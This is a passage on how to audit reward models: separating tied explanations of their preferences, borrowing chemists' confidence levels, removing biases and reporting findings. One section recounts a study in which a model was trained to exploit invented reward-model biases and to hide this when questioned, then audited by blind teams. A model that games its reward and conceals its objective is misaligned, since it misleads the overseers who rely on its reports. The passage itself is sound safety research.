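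Preference labels also can't show why the annotators chose as they did. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a choice as partly a considered judgment and partly a default, such as a habit of picking the more concise answer or the more familiar format. A preference of 1.0 log-odds (the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula) for the shorter answer could be all judgment, all habit, or 0.4 judgment and 0.6 habit. Without further assumptions, every split that adds up to 1.0 fits the data equally well. An auditor can report that the labels favor concise answers, but not that the annotators would still favor them after careful reading. That would take other evidence, such as the annotators' explanations of their choices or the choices some of them make when given more time.

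The same work includes a test of whether any single score could explain the choices. Under a Bradley–Terry model, if annotators prefer A to B and B to C with log-odds of 1 each, they must prefer A to C with log-odds of 2, which means choosing A 88% of the time. If they choose A much less often than that, no Bradley–Terry score fits, and all the tied candidates that assume one are wrong.

### Finding inputs that separate the candidates

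Candidates that fit the available data equally well may disagree on other data. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that 25 reward models with similar accuracy on data like their training data diverged in accuracy on other data. A better fit can even be misleading. In an experiment with simulated agents, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) compared reward functions learned from labels with and without mistakes. The one learned from faulty labels was closer to the true reward on the kind of behavior used to learn the reward, but further away on the behavior that agents produced after training. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) states that, in machine learning generally, the original data give insufficient reason to prefer one nearly optimal model over another.

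The auditor therefore has to look for inputs on which the candidates make different predictions. As an invented example, suppose one candidate says that a reward model prefers the response with more list items, and another says that it prefers the longer response. The two rules pick the same winner in 95% of pairs. The reward model actually follows the list rule 80% of the time, whether or not the two rules agree. The length rule will then match the reward model in

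0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77

or 77% of pairs, against 80% for the list rule. If the auditor tests both rules on 100 random pairs, the length rule will do at least as well as the list rule about 12% of the time.

Only about five of those 100 pairs help to separate the rules, because the other 95 count equally for both. If the reward model's preference matches the list rule in four of the five, that is weak evidence for the list rule. If each preference were equally likely to match either rule, a result at least this favorable to lists would occur 19% of the time (a one-sided p-value of 0.19).

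An auditor who was certain that the reward model follows one of these two rules 80% of the time could conclude more from the 4–1 split, which would be 64 times as likely under the list rule as under the length rule. But that certainty is unjustified, because the reward model might be responding to something else that usually accompanies both lists and length.

It is better to build pairs in which the rules disagree, such as a short response with many list items and a long one with few. Fifty such pairs distinguish the rules as well as 1,000 random pairs. If the reward model again follows the list rule 80% of the time, the expected split is 40–10, which would occur by chance about once in 80,000 tries.

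### Making sure the new pairs don't create another tie

A pair of responses that separates two candidate explanations may leave a third that fits the result as well as the winner. For example, if one response has more list items but fewer words in total, its items must also be shorter on average. A reward model that prefers this response may be rewarding short items, regardless of how many there are. A second comparison can check this.

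| Comparison | "More list items" predicts | "Longer" predicts | "Shorter items" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 items of 10 words, or 4 items of 30 words | the first | the second | the first |
| 8 items of 10 words, or 4 items of 10 words | the first | the first | neither |

If the reward model reliably picks the first response in both comparisons, only the list rule, of the three, predicts both results. A combination of the other two could still fit, so the auditor may need to test more versions with different numbers and lengths of items.

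There is already some evidence that length doesn't explain Skywork-V2-8B's preference for lists in how-to guides, because Wang and colleagues found it using edits meant to keep the length about the same. But the model may be rewarding the order of the content rather than the list format. How-to guides with lists usually also break a process into an ordered sequence of steps, and a preference for doing so is one of the patterns *RewardExplainer* examines. To measure the two effects separately, an auditor could compare four versions: ordered steps as a list, the same steps as a paragraph ("First... Then..."), tips in no particular order as a bulleted list, and the same tips as a paragraph.

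Constructed pairs can be unnatural. A reward model trained on few 10-word list items might treat them differently from ordinary ones. The auditor can check by sampling many responses to real prompts and keeping only the pairs for which the rules make different predictions. In the example, about 50 of 1,000 ordinary pairs would remain. A program can count words and list items, so this filtering takes little effort. If the results differ between natural and constructed pairs, the auditor should report both.

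When many candidates are tied, the most useful pair is one where half of them predict one winner and half predict the other. If every answer were reliable and every split perfectly even, six answers would be enough to narrow 34 candidates to one, and three would be enough for eight. If the right candidate predicts the reward model's choice only 80% of the time, each answer carries at most about 0.28 bits of information, and isolating one of 34 candidates takes about 18 answers on average with ideal pairs and more in practice. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes a similar approach to collecting training data, called active reward modeling, which selects the most informative comparisons for people to label.

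### A different measurement

Sometimes more data of the same kind will not help much, and the best evidence comes from a different kind of data. For example, chemists had failed to work out the structure of the alkaloid TC-6 in 1991 and 1992. Elyashberg and Williams explain that the chemists could assemble some fragments of the molecule, but too many of the connections were ambiguous.

Later, a spectroscopist spent about 48 hours resolving the ambiguities with ACD/Structure Elucidator. The program then generated 353 structures in ten seconds. Removing duplicates left 266, and the right one ranked second.

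A through-space correlation (between atoms that are physically close) and the masses of the molecule's two main fragments, 217 and 232, ruled out the other leading candidates. Neither observation could have determined the structure from scratch, but together they were enough to choose it from a short list.

The chemists had recorded the through-space experiment in 1991 along with the other spectra. Once they had a list of candidates, they could see which part of the experiment's data mattered. An auditor may similarly have overlooked evidence, such as user complaints or some annotators' written explanations of their choices.

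Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for reward functions. If each of two data sources can distinguish reward functions that the other can't, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either has alone. They add that most of the data sources they studied are ambiguous in similar ways, so adding another doesn't always help. An auditor would probably learn less from another thousand labels by the same annotators on the same kinds of responses than from a small set of edited responses.

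### Working through a set of ties

An auditor can handle tied candidates in five steps.

1. *Group them.* Put candidates together if they pick the same winner in nearly every pair. Candidates with equal scores but different predictions belong in different groups.
2. *State what each group shares.* The evidence supports the shared part even when it can't settle the details.
3. *Find inputs on which they disagree.* Look first among existing responses, then construct new ones. A language model can write examples if it sees two candidates and has instructions to make them conflict.
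4. *Query the reward model.* Decide in advance how many pairs to use, so that a lucky early split doesn't end the test.
5. *Report every candidate that remains,* along with the inputs that failed to separate them.

One of Clifford and colleagues' lists shows why the first two steps are useful. It ranks principles by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and five of the top ten favor specific details or concrete examples. The five differ mainly in their exceptions: one exempts hypothetical or imaginative requests, for example, and another exempts requests for brevity. Reporting them as five findings would exaggerate how much the search had found. An auditor could more accurately report one preference for concrete detail, with several possible exceptions.

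The exceptions can also help the auditor choose what to test next. The auditor could compare responses with and without concrete examples, first on requests for imaginative writing and then on requests for a short answer. If concrete examples help in both cases, neither exception is right.

The overall score doesn't show this repetition. Clifford and colleagues also tried choosing principles that corrected each other's mistakes, which produced a more varied list. On held-out pairs, a majority vote was right 65.9% of the time on average with the repetitive lists and 65.8% with the varied lists.

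### Why datasets settle fewer ties

With only a preference dataset, the auditor often has to stop at the third step. The dataset contains a fixed number of pairs that separate any two candidates, sometimes zero. If two candidates agree on 99% of 400 pairs, only four pairs separate them. Even if all four labels match the same candidate, the one-sided p-value is 0.06.

Noise makes these few pairs less informative. If labels follow the right rule 65% of the time instead of 80%, it takes about four times as many separating pairs to reach the same level of confidence. An even split is also harder to interpret, because it could mean that neither rule matters or that half the annotators prefer lists and the other half prefer longer answers. The auditor can check for this if the dataset records who gave each label, but not if it only has one anonymous label per pair.

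Only new labels can break some of these ties, and collecting them works best when the auditor pays only for pairs where the candidates predict different labels. In the list-and-length example, labeling random pairs would waste 95% of the budget.

### When it's safe to leave a tie alone

The auditor doesn't need to choose between the remaining explanations if they all lead to the same action. For example, if the auditor knows that a reward model favors either invented statistics or invented quotations in medical answers but can't tell which, the developer already has enough reason to stop using it to score medical answers.

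Retraining the reward model on edited rejected responses, as in *RewardExplainer*, takes more care. Suppose the auditor can't tell whether a reward model favors answers that repeat the user's question or answers that repeat their own conclusion. The developer can add a repeated question to some rejected responses and a repeated conclusion to others. This covers both possibilities but requires more training data. If every edited response had both faults, the reward model could fit the new data by penalizing only one and might keep rewarding the other.

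A preference for lists and a preference for length need different fixes. Penalizing length when the reward model actually favors lists could make it undervalue thorough answers and still favor short ones full of bullet points. Penalizing lists when it actually favors length could lower the scores of useful instructions and leave the preference for padding in place. In this case, it is worth building the 50 pairs before choosing a penalty.

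A harmless tie may start to matter if the developer uses the reward model for something else. For how-to guides, "more list items" and "longer" make almost the same predictions. If the developer then uses the reward model to train a model that writes novels, the first predicts bullet points in the prose and the second predicts very long chapters.

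## Confirming a finding and reporting how certain it is

The last explanation left after an auditor breaks every tie may still be wrong. Neil Gray, who had worked on the fucosterol tests, made this criticism of DENDRAL in *Dendral and Meta-Dendral* (Gray, 1987), arguing that generating and ranking candidates does not prove a structure. Proof requires X-ray crystallography, which locates the atoms in a crystal from the way it scatters X-rays, or one of the newer NMR methods that trace a molecule's skeleton.

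Gray also disputed claims that chemists used the programs widely. A search for CONGEN's users found only about eight applications that cited it. A graduate student in a natural products laboratory might find three or four new compounds a year, and working out their structures was the enjoyable part of the job. More often, chemists wanted to know roughly what kind of compound a pollutant was, and CONGEN couldn't help with that.

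The DENDRAL team objected strongly. In *Neil Gray's conclusions*, an email to Feigenbaum and Lederberg, Buchanan (1987) called the comments "full of half-truths and innuendos", though he admitted that he had failed to return an earlier draft Gray had sent him for comment. Buchanan and Lederberg (1988) replied publicly in *On Gray's Interpretation of the Dendral Project and Programs*.

However, a check that Lindsay and colleagues later described supports Gray's point about proof. The team gave DENDRAL the constraints from about a dozen published papers, and it often found other structures that fit them. Additional experimental data showed that the chemists' published structures were nearly always correct, but the published constraints alone had not proved it.

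### The chemists' levels of confidence

Chemists often can't prove what a substance is. *Identifying small molecules via high resolution mass spectrometry* (Schymanski, Jeon and colleagues, 2014) points out that it isn't always possible, or even meaningful, to synthesize every substance or check it by another method. The paper proposes a scale for reporting how certain an identification is.

| Level | Claim | Evidence |
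|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed structure | A reference standard (a known sample of the compound) behaves the same way under the same conditions |
| 2a | Probable structure | The spectrum unambiguously matches one in a library or publication |
| 2b | Probable structure | Diagnostic evidence fits this structure and no other |
| 3 | Tentative candidates | The evidence supports a class of structures or several possibilities |
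| 4 | Molecular formula | Only one formula fits |
| 5 | Exact mass | The chemist has a mass of interest but no definite formula |

*AI-Assisted Molecular Structure Prediction from Tandem Mass Spectra* (Yu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drug to which the body has added one oxygen atom. The software can't determine whether the oxygen is on a ring or on the carbon chain next to it. Oxygen on the chain would often make the molecule lose water when it breaks up, while oxygen on the ring usually wouldn't. If the fragments show only that the oxygen is somewhere on the chain, the chemist reports Level 3. If they point to one particular carbon and nothing else fits, the chemist can report Level 2b. Level 1 requires a reference standard that has the same spectrum and takes the same time to pass through a separation column.

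A high score from a prediction program doesn't raise the level. Yu and colleagues warn that a similarity of 0.90 between two spectra doesn't mean 90% certainty. Similarly, a rubric that agrees with a reward model on 76% of pairs doesn't have a 76% chance of being the right explanation.

Agreement between programs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they can make the same mistake. In a 2012 contest, two programs shared a rule for calculating a molecule's mass. The rule gave the wrong mass in two challenges, so both programs searched for the wrong molecules. In a later comparison, four programs all ranked the right structure outside the top 20 for the same 15 compounds, probably because the spectra had few fragments. Two language models that judge the same edited responses could also be wrong in the same way.

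### What an auditor can confirm

An auditor has no reference standard for a preference, but can directly measure how an edit changes a reward model's score, whereas the chemist has to infer a structure from a spectrum. If adding triple spaces to a few hundred answers raises the average score, the reward model favors those edits on those prompts, within sampling error. The auditor still doesn't know whether "triple spaces" is the right description or how far the result extends.

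Repeating the test with new prompts and rewriters, as Wang and colleagues did, addresses part of this uncertainty. But a description that is too narrow, as the one about quotations from named officials might be, can still pass every repetition.

A stronger test is to use the description to predict what happens when someone changes the reward model or trains a language model on it. *RewardExplainer*'s retraining was a test of this kind, although ordinary training pairs produced much of the improvement too.

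### Removing a preference from the reward model

*One Bias After Another* measured biases in five reward models and then tried to remove them. Four were recent, including Skywork-V2-8B, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa.

| Bias | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A wrong answer to a math problem competes with a short or a long right answer | The older model favored long answers, while several newer ones penalized them |
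| Overconfidence | The right answer begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average |
| Sycophancy | The user suggests a wrong answer to a question the reward model otherwise gets right | The models sided with the user 24% to 63% of the time |
| Answer order (new) | The right answer appears in different positions | Results varied by 2% to 28% across positions |
| Model style (new) | The researchers compare scores with how typical a text is of each of ten language models | Correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models |

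The length result shows that a correction can go too far. The developers of the newer models chose training data to remove the preference for long answers, and some of these models now prefer a concise wrong answer to a long correct one.

The correction that Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested doesn't require retraining. Before it computes a score, a reward model represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, h. For length, the researchers averaged these lists over long correct answers and over short correct answers, took the difference, and scaled it to length 1. This gives a direction p. They then subtracted the part of h that lies along p:

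h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Here α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 1 removes that part completely. For example, if α = 1, h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the corrected list is (0, 4).

The correction reduced the effects of length and hedging, and it reduced the effect of answer order in three models. The direction for length came from math answers, but it also worked on RewardBench 2. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The length correction lowered the five models' average accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the hedging correction left it at 70.1%. The correction would have passed the researchers' formal test even with a loss of up to 5 points, about the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard, so the small measured drop is more reassuring than the pass.

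Removing a direction can also remove useful information. In a separate test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between the confidence level each reward model preferred and whether the model could identify the right answer. Full correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-V2-8B. Partial correction (α = 0.5) did not lower the correlation in Skywork-V2-8B.

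When the researchers applied the correction to sycophancy, they couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems. The finding is no less certain, since the direct test had already shown that the models side with mistaken users. The failed correction means only that one direction doesn't separate the bias from useful signals.

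A successful correction is good evidence that the reward model can work without a preference, but weaker evidence that the preference was described correctly. Long and short answers also differ in repetition and in the number of steps they show, so the direction for "length" may include those differences. An auditor could test this by removing a direction computed from answers that differ in repetition but not in length, then checking how much of the apparent length preference disappears.

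### Training a language model on the reward

The preference matters mainly for its effect on the language models that developers train. *One Bias After Another* didn't examine this effect, but it used a test that takes less compute than training. In this test, called best-of-N selection, a fixed language model writes many answers and the reward model picks one. With 64 answers to each math question, the length correction raised the accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. On general prompts, it improved a length-adjusted quality measure for four of the five reward models.

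Full training is a more realistic test, but a real bias may never surface in it. Many developers penalize the language model for moving away from its starting point, with a penalty of strength β. If an attribute always adds Δ to the score and the responses are otherwise alike, the ideal result of training is

odds of the attribute after training = odds before × e^(Δ/β)

Triple spaces add about 1.2 points to the reward on political questions. Suppose the starting model writes them in one answer per million. Ideal training would raise that rate to about 14% with β = 0.1, but only to about 1 in 90,000 with β = 0.5.

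Real training falls short of this ideal because it can reinforce only what the model writes. If the model uses triple spaces in one answer in a million, 100,000 training answers have about a 10% chance of including even one such answer. If none does, the trained model will look fine, but the reward model will still have the bias. Another developer could then use the same reward model on a starting model that sometimes writes triple spaces, and training could reinforce them. To test for this, an auditor can first train the language model on a few examples that have the attribute, then see whether reinforcement learning makes it more common.

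If the behavior does appear, the reward model may not be the cause, since the language model could have learned it from other training data. A fair test is to train two copies of the language model, one on the original reward and one on a corrected version. If the behavior grows only in the first copy, the reward is very probably responsible. Sodhi and colleagues have not run the equivalent experiment with edited rubrics.

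### An audit with a known answer

An auditor can also check the method itself by auditing a model when someone else already knows what the audit should find. Anthropic did this in 2025 with a language model instead of a reward model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes how one team trained the model to do whatever it had learned that reward models favor, even when users wouldn't want it.

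1. The team trained the model on made-up articles, memos and paper abstracts that presented its 52 invented biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, as real.
2. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, using examples followed by reinforcement learning.
3. It also trained the model not to reveal what it was doing when questioned.

The model also began to exploit the other five biases, and sometimes new ones described only in the prompt. It had therefore learned something more general than 47 separate behaviors.

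Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. To succeed, a team had to trace a given odd behavior to the biases and identify more than 90% of them.

| Team | Access | How it found the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | A sparse autoencoder feature led to the made-up documents | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | Odd behaviors and forced openings to the model's replies led to a similar feature | 31 |
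| 3 | Training data, and in practice only the model's outputs | Forced openings made the model mention reward models, and the team searched the data for such terms | 10 |
| 4 | Model's outputs only | It didn't | more than 70 |

The hours measure the time until each team discovered that the model had learned about the made-up biases. Team 3 found the documents by accident, because the same invented name appeared in two sets of training data, but it was about to search for "reward model" anyway.

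The game was probably too easy for the teams with training data. Although only about 450 of the 4.5 million documents described the biases, they did so explicitly. Real preference data contains no such descriptions, and a bias may come from small tendencies across thousands of labels. Marks and colleagues also found afterwards that ordinary semantic search could have found the documents that Teams 1 and 2 found with sparse autoencoders. The four teams differed in size and background, so the results can't show which technique is best.

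Team 4's failure may be more relevant to auditors who can only query a model. The team noticed strange behaviors but identified fewer than 15% of the full set and never found their common cause. Without the data, it couldn't rule out that the model had been trained to do each one separately. An auditor with a list of rewarded attributes can likewise have several true findings without knowing that one broader preference explains them.

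In a similar game for reward models, one team would hide preferences in the training labels and give the auditors only the finished model. This would test the whole audit, including the final report, whereas measuring recall with planted biases mainly tests the search.

### A proposed scale for audit findings

Reward-model auditors could adapt the chemists' scale, as Charbonnet, McDonough and colleagues did for PFASs, a group of pollutants with few reference standards. The scale below is a proposal, and nobody has tested it.

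| Level | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed cause | The evidence for Level 2, plus a change to the reward model, or training on it, that has the predicted result while a control does not |
| 2 | Probable cause | The effect holds with new prompts and a new rewriter, and tests have ruled out the known rival descriptions |
| 3 | Tentative cause | Adding the attribute changes the score on new prompts, but other descriptions still fit |
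| 4 | Pattern | The description predicts scores or labels on held-out prompts better than simple controls do |
| 5 | Unexplained score | Some response gets a surprising score, and nobody has a general description |

The high score for "sonder" as the greatest thing ever is at Level 5. The finding that refusals lose votes on LMArena is at Level 4 because it rests on existing labels. The finding about quotations from named officials is at Level 3 because a preference for invented detail could explain the same results. The finding about triple spaces is close to Level 2, but an auditor would first need to compare them with double spaces and other odd spacing on the same prompts. The DeBERTa model's preference for length comes closest to Level 1, though it still needs a control such as the one for repetition.

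Level 2 is weaker here than in the chemists' version, because an auditor can rule out only the descriptions somebody has thought of, while a chemist can sometimes show that no other structure fits.

Many true findings will never reach Level 1. According to *Identifying Food Packaging Migrants*, chemists often can't get past Level 2 for substances that leak from packaging into food, because no reference standards exist. Sycophancy could also stay at Level 2 if nobody finds a clean way to remove it. Findings about a preference dataset will usually stay at Level 4 unless the auditor pays for new labels.

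The levels describe how strong the evidence is, not how harmful the bias is. A developer may reasonably act on a Level 3 finding about medical answers before a Level 1 finding about bold text.

### What to include in the report

A level can't convey all the evidence behind it, which Alygizakis (2023) describes as a continuing difficulty with the chemists' scale. Yu and colleagues therefore suggest a short record for each identification that includes the leading alternatives and any evidence against the preferred structure. An audit could use a similar record, as in this invented example.

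| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and level | Praising the user's question raises the score on homework questions (Level 3) |
| Candidate space | One-sentence descriptions in English, excluding anything about factual accuracy |
| Prompts and responses | 240 new homework questions in English, with answers from six language models |
| Candidates tried | 256 proposed, 64 tested, 10 tested again on new prompts |
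| Models used | Names and versions of the reward model, proposer, judge and rewriters |
| Effect | +0.5 points (95% interval 0.2 to 0.8), with a higher score in 71% of pairs |
| Controls | A neutral sentence of the same length added 0.1 points |
| Ties | Praise for the question and praise for the user had the same effect |
| Evidence against | No effect on math homework |
| Trained models | No test yet |
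| Cost | $300 and 12 hours of the auditor's time |

Readers can use the number of candidates tested to judge how easily a finding could have arisen by chance, and the effort spent to interpret a report of no findings. A two-hour search that finds nothing is weak evidence that there is nothing to find, since a team in Anthropic's game could work for more than 70 researcher-hours and miss the answer.

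The auditor should also keep the failed candidates and the exact instructions given to each model. Lindsay and colleagues expected their programs to keep a similar laboratory notebook, with the starting assumptions, the steps of reasoning and everything the chemist typed, including the mistakes. If someone later proposes a better explanation, the auditor can check these records to see whether it was already considered.
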